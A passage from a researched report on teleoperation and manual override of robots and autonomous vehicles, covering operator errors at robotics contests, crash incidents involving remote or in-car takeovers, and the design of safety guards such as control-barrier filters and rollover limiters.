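An operator who has been doing something else needs time to catch up. *When Context Dominates* (2026) describes this problem in partly self-driving cars. Drivers who turn to other tasks fall "out of the loop", so they know less about their surroundings and respond more slowly when they have to take over. Someone supervising several robots may not have checked the one in trouble for minutes, and has to find out where it is, what it was trying to do and what has already gone wrong.

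*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover experiments, defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers often measure this interval, but a short one is weak evidence that the takeover was safe, because an operator can push a stick within two seconds without knowing that there is a drop behind the robot.

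Stopping the robot before the operator takes over removes much of the time pressure. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a sequence based on interviews with experts. The vehicle alerts the operator while bringing itself to a safe state, usually a standstill. The operator connects, assesses the situation and only then takes over. Ten seconds of looking around only delays a stationary robot, whereas a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 15 metres in that time.

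But the sequence starts when the vehicle detects that it needs help. The storeroom robot heading for the unmapped stairwell detects nothing wrong, so the operator has to notice the danger and take over while the robot is moving.

### A skilled operator with a better view

Manual control can still outperform software when the operator has enough skill and information. *Manual, Semi or Fully Autonomous Flipper Control?* (Číhala, Pecka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated robot that climbs using four flippers, which are tracked arms it can raise and lower. The robot had to cross 13 obstacles made from pallets, stairs and ramps. A person always controlled its speed and direction, so the methods differed only in how they moved the flippers.

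The researchers scored quality by how smoothly the robot moved and how well its body stayed clear of the ground. They estimated the operator's mental load from how long the operator used the buttons and sticks.

| Flipper control | Quality | Load | Obstacles crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator moves each flipper | 0.774 | 0.553 | 13 |
| Operator switches between two automatic routines | 0.738 | 0.400 | 13 |
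| Software picks from preset positions | 0.704 | 0.357 | 13 |
| Software sets each flipper freely | 0.322 | 0.683 | 6 |

Manual control got the best quality score, but the operator was experienced and watched the robot from outside, a view that a camera on the robot can't give. Even from there, the robot's body always hid at least one flipper, which made it hard to keep them all on the ground. The ride was also rougher than with the preset positions. When inexperienced operators moved each flipper themselves, the results were clearly worse than with the other methods.

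Číhala and colleagues also conclude that unreliable automation can be more work for the operator than no automation, because the operator has to make up for its mistakes. They report seeing this in field tests, but their load scores are poor evidence for it because the scoring rule assigns the maximum load to every obstacle the robot fails to cross. On the six obstacles that the robot did cross with the least reliable software, the operator's load averaged 0.31, compared with 0.53 for manual control on the same six.

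### Operator error at the Robotics Challenge

At the 2015 final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, teams had an hour to complete eight tasks. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues reviewed videos and the teams' own reports in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors that led to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a reset, in which people had to go in and help the robot. Time pressure caused operators to make mistakes, but the researchers found no sign that robots fell because they moved too fast.

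Atkeson and colleagues entered the contest thinking the robots were the main problem and left thinking it was the operators. They also credit the operators with the robots' good performance. Operators typically found the objects and could correct the planned footsteps, while software kept the robots balanced. A person who makes most of the difficult judgements will also make many of the mistakes, and no robot ran fully autonomously for comparison, so the reports don't show that the robots would have done better alone. Some failures also had several causes. Team IHMC had operator errors on the first day, but a software bug also contributed to its robot's fall on the stairs.

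NimbRo's robot completed seven of the eight tasks in 34 minutes on its first run, but during the next day's run an operator triggered the wrong motion. Schwarz and colleagues admit that their interfaces were "not designed to protect against dangerous operator commands".

The robot then got caught in debris that it had pushed through the day before. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that the operators hadn't been aware enough of its surroundings to avoid this. The team had been practising full runs for only about two weeks and had never practised freeing the robot. The long struggle overheated several motors until they failed. The robot eventually got through, but the delay was one reason the team didn't attempt the stairs.

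Team CERBERUS had similar trouble in its first two events of the later Subterranean Challenge, where operator errors made up a significant fraction of its mistakes. The team blamed the pressure of competition, too little practice in unfamiliar places, and having to control several robots through several computers.

### What practice and better interfaces changed

The WPI-CMU team planned for mistakes by having its robot take four seconds over each step, slow enough for the operators to pause it at any point. On the first day, the operators noticed that a foot had landed across two concrete blocks, stopped the robot and worked out a way to recover.

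The robot also had software that estimated outside forces on its body. If those forces were likely to push it over, the software froze its movements but kept it balancing. On the second day, a forearm failed during the cutting task and wedged the drill into the wall, which pushed the robot backwards. The software stopped the motion before the robot fell, and an operator then got it out of danger.

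WPI-CMU was the only team to attempt every task on both days without a fall or a reset, and it scored 14 of 16 points. Its operators had practised for months and still made errors. The team worked slowly and nearly ran out of time on the first run, which ended about 30 seconds before the limit. Two runs by one team aren't enough to separate the effect of the slow pace from that of the software or the operators' skill.

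Atkeson and colleagues recommend interfaces that show little information and offer few choices, ideally with a green button to go and a much larger red one to stop. But they found that operators wanted to control their robots at many levels, from single joints to whole tasks, and to switch between levels quickly. An interface can't fully satisfy both demands. One compromise is to hide the detailed controls until the operator asks for them.

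Combining data from several sensors in one view can reduce the number of things on the operator's screen without removing information. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) compared the teams' methods with their results. Teams did better when they combined sensor data this way, with more than one viewpoint available, and when they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's. These are correlations, and a team that built a better display may also have built a better robot.

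CERBERUS made similar changes before the Subterranean final. It put control of all the robots on one computer and let only the selected robot send video, which saved radio capacity and kept the supervisor's attention on one robot at a time. Two people trained as supervisor during the final year, with at least one practice a month at an underground site. The team also gave the supervisor less driving to do. The supervisor mostly assigned areas to explore instead of telling each robot where to go and how to get there. The supervisor chose waypoints only as a last resort, and even then the robot found its own path.

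## Incidents in which override caused or failed to prevent damage

Operator errors at the robotics contests mostly made teams lose time and points. Elsewhere, accidents involving manual control have destroyed machines and injured people, but the records are uneven. Companies that run self-driving cars in the US must report crashes to NHTSA. Research robots have no comparable system, so an accident usually becomes public only if the robot's owners write about it.

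In some accidents, the machine went beyond its physical limits. In others, the person driving missed a hazard, taking over disabled a safeguard, or nobody could take over in time. Some accidents fit more than one description, and sometimes the record doesn't establish who or what was in control.

### Falls on stairs and slopes

In February 2020, a robot fell down a staircase in an unfinished nuclear power plant at Satsop, Washington. It belonged to CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, a team from the Czech Technical University and Canada's Université Laval that was competing in an earlier round of the Subterranean Challenge. The robot drove on two main tracks and had four flippers, which its software positioned to suit the ground.

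*System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (Rouček, Pecka and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that fell while climbing stairs to the upper level on the operator's command. An overload reset its motor controllers, a common fault on the team's ageing hardware, and the robot began a recovery routine that the team had written for the previous round, in a coal mine. The routine restarts the software first and then the hardware. On a mine floor, the robot stands still during a restart, but on the stairs its back flippers were holding it in place. They loosened when the motor controllers restarted, and the robot tumbled down.

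Only a camera mount broke, but the robot could no longer drive. It had landed in a position its software had never encountered, and it turned its flippers at random until the operator shut it down remotely.

The operator's decision to climb put the robot at risk, but that alone doesn't make the fall a failure of manual override. Rouček and colleagues don't say whether the operator was using a joystick or had only set a destination, and the same overload could have happened on an autonomous climb. The recovery routine turned the fault into a fall because it was designed as if a restart were safe on any ground. Releasing a dead-man control on a steep descent can be dangerous for a similar reason.

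Software can also tip a robot over. The team later tested its robots in a natural cave in Moravia, where a wheeled Husky ran off to one side during autonomous navigation trials and flipped. Rouček and colleagues attribute this to the robot's map, which added a safety margin around walls but not around drop-offs. The lidar bore the robot's full weight and survived.

The 1994 fall of Dante II is harder to classify. Carnegie Mellon University built the eight-legged robot for NASA and sent it into the crater of Mount Spurr, an Alaskan volcano. It weighed 1,700 pounds (about 770 kilograms) and could lower itself down steep ground on a tether. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Attempt to Lift Robot Out of Volcano Succeeds*, it tipped over on August 5 while climbing out, after getting stuck in mud on a 30-degree slope. Snow had made the walk down easy but had since melted in warm weather.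 A helicopter lifted the robot out more than a week later.

It is uncertain whether Dante II was under supervised autonomy or direct teleoperation when it fell. Its operators were 120 kilometres away. *Dante II* (Bares and Wettergreen, 1999) describes the mission as a combination of the two modes, but its summary doesn't connect the fall with either, so the fall can't count as evidence for or against override. In either mode, the successful descent was a poor guide to the way back, because the ground had changed since the robot last crossed it.

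Bares and Wettergreen concluded that future autonomous systems should detect when they need human support, because Dante II relied on people for constant oversight. This ability would help a robot that is visibly stuck more than one like the Husky in the cave, whose map showed nothing wrong.

### Collisions with things the operator missed

The Czech and Canadian team had another accident at Satsop during the second run, while the operator was trying to drive a tracked robot with a joystick and its cameras. Rouček and colleagues report that both the joystick commands and the images lagged by a few seconds, and that the control program kept crashing. The robot's rotating lidar hit a wall and stopped turning, and the robot lost track of its position.

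At its top speed of 0.4 m/s, the robot could travel 1.2 metres in three seconds. The operator took full responsibility. According to the account, the robot had judged the wall to be traversable, so its software may also have failed to protect it. It isn't clear whether that judgement had any effect while the operator was using the joystick.

In the same run, the operator used a joystick and camera to drive another tracked robot down a flight of stairs without an accident. Stairs are usually harder to handle than a wall, but this robot was still within range of the fast network and the images arrived properly. The better link is the most obvious explanation for the different outcomes, though two drives are not enough to prove it.

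Tesla's robotaxis in Texas have crashed several times while remote operators were driving them. Tesla initially withheld the descriptions of all its robotaxi crashes as confidential. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that the descriptions, once released, showed that remote operators had been driving in two of the crashes. By November 24, 2026, the newsletter Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, had counted five such crashes among 43 since July 2025.

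The details below come from Tesla's reports to NHTSA, as described in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxi,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) and *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (Electrek, 2026).

| Crash | Situation | Movement during remote control | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | Car wouldn't go forward | Sped up, turned left and mounted a kerb | Metal fence, 8 mph |
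| Austin, January 2026 | Car had stopped and needed help with navigation | Went straight on | Construction barricade, 9 mph |
| Houston, May 2026 | Car had stopped on a dead-end road | Entered a grassy slope | Hidden tree stump, 2 mph |
| Dallas, August 2026 | Car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | Moved forward | The SUV, 0.4 mph |
| Austin, August 2026 | Alley with a utility pole on one side and a dumpster on the other | Went straight on | The dumpster, 1 mph |

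None of the cars was carrying passengers. In the first two crashes, a safety monitor was in the car and had asked for help.

Copies of two of the NHTSA records support these descriptions. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), on the Houston crash, lists a speed of 2 mph, clear weather and no reported injuries. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), on the January crash, states that the barricade scraped the car's front left fender and tyre. Both state that involvement in a crash doesn't establish fault.

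The Houston report doesn't establish who steered the car onto the grass. Tesla wrote that the car entered the slope while its automated driving system "was being supported remotely", and that it hit the stump as the operator "continued to recover the vehicle". The operator was evidently in control by the end. The car's own software might also have missed a stump hidden by grass, but staying on the road would have avoided it whether or not anyone saw it.

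Delay may have contributed more to the faster crashes. If the link adds 0.4 seconds in total and the operator takes a second to react, a car at 8 mph travels about 5 metres before it starts to brake. These figures are illustrative, because Tesla's reports on the Houston and January crashes don't give the delay or describe the operator's view. In WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*, the independent researcher Noah Goodall says that the first two crashes "raise questions about what the teleoperator can see", including the coverage and resolution of the images. He also raises concerns about delay.

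With the same delay and reaction time, the car in Dallas would have travelled only about 25 centimetres, which could still be more than its distance from the SUV. Driving slowly reduces the damage, but the operator may still not know how much room there is beside the car.

The Houston and January records also don't show whether the car could brake for an obstacle on its own while the operator was driving. Either it could and this protection didn't prevent either collision, or the operator lacked a check that might have caught the barricade, which is much easier to detect than a stump in grass.

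A driver sitting in the vehicle can miss a hazard too. In October 2018, a Waymo test car was driving itself in Mountain View, California, when a car on its left began to move into its lane. The test driver took over and steered right, hitting and injuring a motorcyclist who was coming up from behind. Waymo said the test driver had been watching the other car and hadn't seen the motorcycle.

Waymo also said its simulation showed that the software would have avoided the collision by slowing down and staying in its lane. Most accident reports lack such an estimate of what would have happened without the takeover. But this one comes from the company whose software was in question, and it depends on assumptions about how the other two road users would have reacted. The case still clearly shows how a person can respond correctly to one danger and create another. The driver was concentrating on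 one car, while the software had sensors facing in all directions.

### Protections that the takeover removed

Some manual commands are meant to remove a protection. At Satsop, the operator had a "force follow" command that made a robot drive in a straight line to a marker regardless of obstacles. In the second run, a Husky registered obstacles all around it and couldn't move. The operator used the command to free it two minutes before the run ended.

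Before the third run, the team made its robots more cautious about rough ground to keep them from getting stuck on debris. Rouček and colleagues say that almost none of the robots would then cross anything that wasn't completely flat. The operator therefore had to bypass their obstacle checks much more often, driving them with "force follow" for most of the run.

The fall on the stairs happened during this run. The account doesn't specify whether the operator used "force follow" for the climb, but the motor controllers would have been just as liable to reset under another command, so it would be wrong to blame the missing obstacle check for the fall. The run does show that making a planner stricter doesn't necessarily make the whole system safer, because people find ways around an overly restrictive planner.

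On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing someone inside. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), says that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to remain responsible for the car. Before the crash, the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

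The speed limit was 30 mph, and the road ended at a junction where all traffic had to turn right. The car went straight on and was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. At that speed, it had over five times the kinetic energy it would have had at the limit. The driver had minor injuries.

An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) contrasts the data with the driver's statement to police that the self-driving software was on. Both the data and the statement can be true, since a driver can engage the system and then override it with the pedal. The story treats the finding as a sign that the software wasn't to blame. That may be right, but the NTSB hasn't determined a probable cause.

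The preliminary report doesn't cover why the driver pressed the pedal that far. The driver may have done so deliberately or mistaken it for the brake. The report also doesn't cover whether the software was still steering or whether any automatic braking was active. These details matter because a driver who overrides only the speed could believe that the software is still handling the turn.

It is unclear whether manual control caused the 2021 crash of a small autonomous shuttle in Whitby, Ontario. The shuttle left the road and hit a tree, seriously injuring the attendant on board. Police said it was in manual mode, so its autonomy system probably wasn't choosing the route, but that doesn't explain why it left the road. The attendant could have made a mistake, the controls or brakes could have failed, or the shuttle could have been going too fast for the bend or slope. It is also unclear which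 protections were still running. Without that information, the crash can be classed as an accident under manual control but not attributed to it.

### When nobody could take over in time

An override can also fail because the person never gets to use it. In November 2017, a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas met a truck that was backing into an alley. The shuttle stopped, but the truck kept reversing and hit it at low speed. Nobody was injured.

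An attendant was on board, but the hand-held controller for driving the shuttle manually was stowed. The attendant pressed an emergency stop, which couldn't move the shuttle out of the truck's path. The NTSB attributed the probable cause mainly to the truck driver, who expected the shuttle to stop further away. It also found that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control, and listed this as a contributing factor.

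This is the opposite of the Waymo collision. The shuttle's software correctly stopped for the truck but had no suitable response when the truck kept coming. A person could see that reversing might help, but the attendant might not have succeeded even with the controller in hand. They would still have had to recognise the danger, switch modes, check behind the shuttle and reverse before the truck arrived.

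TuSimple's safety driver had a steering wheel within reach but was too late to keep the truck from hitting the barrier. A person with access to the controls also needs enough time to intervene, which depends on how fast the vehicle is moving and how early they notice the problem.

A robot can also undo a remote operator's override. One of the tracked robots at Satsop turned back towards the base whenever the operator hadn't given it a new waypoint in the previous 30 seconds, because its exploration software directed it to an unexplored area near the base. The operator had to keep redirecting it, with commands that took about 10 seconds to arrive. Rouček and colleagues don't report any damage from this, but if the robot had been turning back towards a hole, a single late command could have led to serious damage.

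A supervisor with several robots may also be too busy with one to rescue another. This happened to MARBLE's supervisor when the second Spot fell in the cave.

### How many takeovers went well?

Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This sounds damning, but it would be true of any company's crash reports. An operator who gets a car out of a dead end without hitting anything doesn't generate a crash report. To work out how risky takeovers are, we need to know how many there were:

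crash rate per takeover = crashes during takeovers / all takeovers

The number of incidents is public, but Electrek notes that Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators intervene, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate of incidents per intervention. In February 2026, US Senator Ed Markey wrote to seven autonomous vehicle companies with questions about their remote staff. His office reports that all seven refused to disclose how often those staff step in.

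Three remote-driving crashes have occurred since Tesla began running cars without safety monitors in January 2026. Motorhead puts the driverless fleet's total distance at nearly 2 million miles through September. The table shows what the crash rate would be for different frequencies of takeover, assuming 2 million miles.

| Assumed distance between takeovers | Takeovers | Crashes per 1,000 takeovers |
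|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 20,000 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 miles | 2,000 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 miles | 200 | 15 |

The three crashes could mean that remote driving almost always goes well or that it fails once in every 67 attempts. Even with an exact count of takeovers, the crash rate would still be uncertain because three crashes is such a small number. With 2,000 takeovers, for example, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 4.4 crashes per 1,000.

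Crashes during remote driving are also easy to undercount. A search using only the field for driver or operator type would find three of the five. Tesla entered "None" in that field for the January crash, although the description says a teleoperator had taken over. The July 2025 crash wasn't coded as remote driving either.

Tesla also reported its automated driving system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes. NHTSA sorts crashes by the type of automation that companies report as engaged, so its totals can count a crash as involving automated driving even if a person was controlling the vehicle. Only the written descriptions distinguish these cases, and Tesla's weren't public until May 2026.

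Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. But Waymo says that its remote staff advise its cars and don't drive them. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some of them can prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, and Waymo says this has never happened outside training. Without takeovers on public roads, there can't be crashes during takeovers. The lack of such crashes is a good argument for avoiding remote driving where possible, but it doesn't show how well Waymo's staff would drive remotely.

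Reports on whole missions are more helpful than accident databases because they include at least some of the successes. Rouček and colleagues describe four stretches of joystick driving at Satsop. One ended with the damaged lidar, and an accident database would have included only that one. In the others, the operator took a robot down the stairs, moved one with a broken lidar to a crossroads, and positioned one as a radio relay. Four drives are far too few to estimate an accident rate, and the paper may have left out uneventful ones.

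### Why the operator gets the hard cases

Even if Tesla published data on its takeovers, comparing crashes per mile under remote control with crashes per mile under the software could be misleading. For example, 2,000 takeovers of 50 metres each would cover about 62 miles, so three crashes would amount to one every 21 miles. The driverless fleet's other 21 crashes would amount to roughly one every 95,000 miles. Remote operators would therefore appear thousands of times more dangerous than the software.

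Most of that difference could come from where each drives. The software covers long stretches of ordinary road and can request an operator when it gets into trouble. The operator then starts in a dead end or a narrow gap beside a concrete mixer. Handing over the hardest few metres improves the software's record and worsens the operator's, even if both would have done equally badly there.

Crash totals don't reflect how severe each crash was or who was at fault. A touch at 0.4 mph counts the same as a crash at highway speed. Many of the software's crashes were other drivers' fault, according to Electrek, whereas the remote operators hit a stationary object each time.

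A fair test would compare how different drivers handle the same situation. A company could recreate the gap in Dallas on a closed site and have remote operators, people in the driver's seat and the software each attempt it many times. The test would also have to include leaving the car where it was.

The option of staying put makes the Tesla cases easier to judge than most of the takeovers at the underground contests. In four of the five, the car had already stopped or couldn't proceed. Motorhead notes that the fifth report doesn't explain why the operator was needed. The takeovers probably caused the four collisions, with a fence, a barricade, a stump and a parked SUV, in the narrow sense that a car that stayed put wouldn't have hit anything.

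A car left where it stopped can also block a fire engine or be hit by another vehicle, and sending someone to collect it takes time. Risking a scrape at walking pace may be reasonable if it clears a road quickly. It is harder to justify driving at 8 or 9 mph right after taking over a car whose software failed to find a way forward.

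## Guards that stay on while a person drives

An automatic check that kept working while the operator drove might have prevented some of those collisions, because software on the car can brake without waiting for video to reach a person. Whether manual control switches such a check off depends largely on where the builder puts it.

### Before or after the multiplexer

Suppose the storeroom robot has a safety filter that stops it from driving into obstacles. A filter between the planner and the command multiplexer checks only the planner's commands, because joystick commands reach the multiplexer by another channel. A filter between the multiplexer and the wheel component checks every command, including those from the joystick.

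Some robots blend the operator's command with the software's instead of choosing between them. Two safe commands can combine into an unsafe one, so the safety filter has to check the blended command. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) places the filter after the blend.

Putting the filter last makes every command depend on it, so if it crashes, the operator may be unable to drive the robot at all. A falsely detected obstacle blocks the operator's commands as well as the planner's.

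A guard can also cover only some of the ways a person controls a robot. Clearpath Robotics' *Assisted Teleoperation* describes a guard for the company's outdoor robots that covers the on-screen joystick and two kinds of game controller. It doesn't cover commands from a keyboard or an external program, so a driver who switches from the joystick to the keyboard loses the protection.

### Slowing down near obstacles

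The simplest guards are the wheel component's fixed limits on speed and acceleration. These limits don't depend on the surroundings, so they stay the same even if the robot mistakes a bush for a wall.

Clearpath's guard instead lowers the speed limit as the robot's lidar detects an obstacle getting closer, and stops the robot if the operator keeps driving towards it. Nav2's collision monitor similarly slows or stops the robot when something enters a zone around the robot. The monitor reads the sensors directly, without the map, and protects an operator only if the builder routes the joystick commands through it.

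Such a guard can let a robot drive faster and still stop in time. If the robot starts braking 0.1 s after detecting an obstacle and slows at 1 m/s², the stopping-distance formula gives a maximum speed of about 1.9 m/s with 2 metres of clear floor. The limit was about 1.04 m/s when a remote operator had to notice the obstacle and react. With half a metre of clear floor, the guard would allow about 0.9 m/s.

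These figures assume that the sensors detect the obstacle. Clearpath warns that performance drops in rain, snow and tall grass, and that the guard can't prevent collisions in the robot's blind spots. If the guard loses contact with one of its sensors, it turns itself off and displays a warning. The operator can still drive the robot, but without protection. Stopping the robot instead would be safer near people, but a broken sensor would then leave it stranded.

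### Choosing the closest safe command

A guard that only slows or stops a robot can interfere more than necessary. If an operator drives diagonally towards a wall, for example, only the movement towards the wall is dangerous. A control-barrier filter instead searches for the smallest change that makes the command safe.

It relies on a safety function h(x), where x is the state of the robot, including its position and speed. The function is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, give the rule for a filter that checks commands at regular intervals. A command is acceptable if

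h(next state) − h(current state) ≥ −α · h(current state)

where α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. The robot can use up at most a fraction α of its remaining margin in each step. Among the commands that satisfy this rule, the filter picks the one closest to the operator's, by minimising

‖u − u_operator‖²

where u is the command it sends. A safe command goes through unchanged.

For example, let h be the distance to a wall minus a half-metre margin, with α = 0.1 and ten checks a second. When h is 0.2 metres, the robot can approach the wall at no more than 0.2 m/s, so if the operator asks for 0.6 m/s straight at the wall, the filter sends 0.2 m/s. When h is 0, the filter blocks any further approach but still lets the robot reverse.

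The rule works only if the robot can always satisfy it. In this example, the filter allows 3 m/s when h is 3 metres, but the robot would then have to brake at 3 m/s² to keep satisfying the rule. If it can brake at only 1 m/s², it may soon have no command left that satisfies the rule. The builder then has to choose a smaller α or include braking distance in h. The safety function can also describe other limits, such as how far the robot is from tipping over.

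An alternative is a last-resort filter, which leaves the driver alone until the robot reaches the edge of safety and then takes over completely. Oh and colleagues split 83 people into three groups, which drove in a car-racing simulator with a control-barrier filter, a last-resort filter or no help. The control-barrier filter improved safety and satisfaction over no help without reducing the drivers' control or comfort. It also did better than the last-resort filter on control, comfort and satisfaction, and was at least as good at preventing failures.

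The drivers sat at a steering wheel with an immediate view of the track, so the study doesn't cover the delays of remote driving. A neural network learned the safety function from over three weeks of simulated driving. The function can be wrong in situations that were rare in training, and the mathematical guarantee holds only if the function is right. Arrows on the screen showed which way the filter had changed the steering or braking, and by how much, which would also be useful to a remote operator.

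A filter can also look further ahead. *Steer with Me* (Schimpe and Diermeyer, 2020) describes one for a situation much like the Tesla cases, where a remote operator takes over a car that has stopped because its planner can't find a way through. The operator sets the speed, and the software predicts the car's path over the next 2.4 seconds and corrects the steering if the front corners would get too close to an obstacle. In a simulated car park, the filter kept the car clear of a parked vehicle whose distance the operator had misjudged. The test used a program as the operator, so it doesn't show how a person would react to a steering correction.

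People have tested control-barrier filters on real robots by trying to defeat them. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), an operator repeatedly commanded a humanoid's hand towards an obstacle. Each time, the filter changed the motion and no collision occurred. QR markers on the obstacle showed its position, so the experiment did not test the robot's ability to recognise obstacles.

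### A rollover guard with two sensors

HOUND, the small off-road car whose designers derived the tip-over limit, has a guard against tipping over, the danger that operators are worst placed to notice. Talia and colleagues turned the guard on by default in both manual and autonomous modes. It uses only the wheel speed and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, so it needs no map or position estimate.

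The first part limits the steering angle before the car starts to tip. For a turn whose outside is on the downhill side, the largest angle is

δ_max = arctan((A_c − g sin φ) · l / v²)

where A_c is the sideways acceleration at which the wheels lift, φ is the side slope and l is the distance between the axles. HOUND's wheels lift at a ratio of sideways to vertical acceleration of about 0.9. With axles 0.25 metres apart, this allows about 14 degrees of steering at 3 m/s on level ground but only 3.5 degrees at 6 m/s. On a 20-degree side slope, the limit at 3 m/s falls to about 8 degrees.

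The formula leaves out tyre slip, so it overestimates how sharply the car turns, and the limit is stricter than necessary. Talia and colleagues let the steering exceed the limit by a fixed amount, which was 30% of the maximum steering angle in their tests.

The second part corrects the steering when that allowance turns out to be too generous. It compares the measured ratio of sideways to vertical acceleration with the limit, and also takes into account how fast the car is rolling. To change the sideways acceleration by ΔA, it changes the steering angle δ by

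Δδ = ΔA · l · cos²δ / v²

It repeats this until the measured acceleration is back within the limit, so it still works when the tyres slip and the first formula is inaccurate.

The guard uses steering, not braking, to prevent rollovers. HOUND's steering can swing from 15 degrees one way to 15 degrees the other in a tenth of a second, which changes sideways acceleration about four times as fast as even very hard braking would. Braking in a turn also shifts weight onto the front tyres, which can briefly tighten the turn and cause the rollover that the braking was meant to prevent.

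Steering to prevent a rollover has its own drawback, because it widens the turn and the guard has no information about obstacles. If the operator is turning sharply to avoid a tree, the guard could send the car into it.

Talia and colleagues compared the guard on and off in simulation. A planner, not a person, drove the small car around two courses on flat ground 50 times each, using a friction estimate that was a third too low. Each rollover added one second to the time.

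| Course | Guard | Average rollovers per run | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight turns | Off | 2.28 | 11.0 s |
| Tight turns | On | 0 | 8.4 s |
| Shallow turns | Off | 0.16 | 17.6 s |
| Shallow turns | On | 0 | 17.1 s |

Even without counting the penalties, the car was slightly faster with the guard on, because the corrections smoothed out the planner's excessive steering. In a harsher test, the researchers turned the wheels of a small and a large car as far as they would go at a fixed speed, on both flat and rough ground. The guard prevented every rollover in three of the four combinations. With it on, the cars still reached at least 83% of their unguarded peak ratio of sideways to vertical acceleration, so they kept most of their turning ability.

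On real ground, HOUND covered about 50 kilometres with the guard always on:

| Mode | Distance | Rollovers | Average vertical acceleration 0.2 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | About 38 km | 1 | 0.75 m/s² |
| Autonomous | About 12 km | 2 | 3.29 m/s² |

An accelerometer in a car at rest on level ground would read 9.81 m/s². The low readings mean that HOUND was close to weightless just before it rolled over, probably because its wheels had left the ground, and steering can't correct a car in the air. The only damage was to a cheap lidar mount that was designed to break.

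These trials don't show how many rollovers the guard prevented, because nobody drove the same routes with it off. The three rollovers also don't show that manual driving was safer than autonomous driving. The car averaged only about 2.2 m/s, so much of the driving was fairly gentle, although it sometimes reached 7 or 8 m/s.

Baxter and colleagues note that at very high speeds, steering may not be able to prevent a rollover, so the vehicle has to slow down. It has to slow down before it reaches the bump, which requires some information about the ground ahead, and HOUND's guard doesn't have any.

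### Predicting how the ground will respond

In *CAHSOR*, Pokhrel, Nazeri and colleagues (2024) describe a guard that accounts for the surface. They drove a four-wheeled robot, about a sixth the size of a car, for half an hour and trained a model on the data. From camera images, speed and inertial readings, the model predicts how much a command would make the vehicle slide, roll or shake. When a person drives, the software picks the command closest to theirs that keeps all three within limits.

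In tests on rocks, grass and pavement, the driver tried to go as fast as possible, up to 4.8 m/s. The software slowed the vehicle on rocks even when it was going straight, on grass to prevent sliding, and in fast turns on pavement to prevent roll. A fixed speed limit would be the same in all three cases.

This guard didn't always prevent roll in advance. Pokhrel and colleagues explain that preventing roll requires more accurate predictions at each instant than preventing sliding or shaking. While a person was driving, the model also used earlier camera images to assess the ground under the vehicle, not the ground it was about to reach. A feedback correction like HOUND's could complement the model by reacting to roll it failed to predict.

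The paper's headline result, a 62% reduction in instability with an 8.6% loss of average speed, is poor evidence of what happens when a person drives. The speed figure matches the autonomous trials, where the average fell from 4.29 to 3.92 m/s, and Pokhrel and colleagues give no such average for the human driver. They expect the model to work only on surfaces like those in its training data, and not on others such as mud or gravel.

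### Stopping so that a person can take over

Some guards stop the robot and leave the recovery to a person. WPI-CMU's humanoid from the DARPA Robotics Challenge, whose software kept it upright when its forearm failed, had one of these. Atkeson and colleagues based the guard on the capture point, roughly where on the ground a robot would have to put its weight to come to rest. This point depends on the position and speed of the robot's centre of mass.

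The team corrected this point for outside forces, such as a wall pushing back on the robot's hand. If the corrected point left a safe area between and around the feet while the arms were moving, the software froze the arms.

A similar check worked while the robot was walking. In a rehearsal, the robot was stepping sideways through a doorway when the cage around its head caught on the frame. The software detected an unexpected sideways force, kept both feet on the ground and stopped. Atkeson and colleagues found that simply stopping gave the operator enough time to step in and free the robot.

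However, stopping isn't always safe. The team, like MIT's, turned off fall detection while the robot climbed out of the car, because it was hard to work out a reliable recovery there. An operator would have had to deal with any problem alone.

IHMC's operators heard warning beeps when the robot's capture point was about 2 centimetres off, and the beeps came faster as the error grew. At 4 centimetres, the software stopped the arms. The team reported that this guard prevented some falls and greatly reduced the attention operators had to pay to collisions. It also let them be less cautious, which is reasonable only while the guard is working.

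Guards can limit force as well as movement. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that tightens bolts on pipe joints and lets an operator take over with a hand-held device if something goes wrong. In both automatic and manual modes, commands pass through a controller that makes the arm yield when it meets resistance. The controller also discards any commanded position that is too far from the arm's current one, so a sudden jump in the input can't cause a sudden large movement.

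To measure the effect, the researchers pushed a misaligned socket against a bolt 40 times. The peak force averaged 50 newtons with the yielding controller and 163 with a rigid one. Every trial with the rigid controller ended in a safety stop, and none with the yielding controller did. The movements were scripted, so the figures don't show how much force an operator would have used during a recovery.

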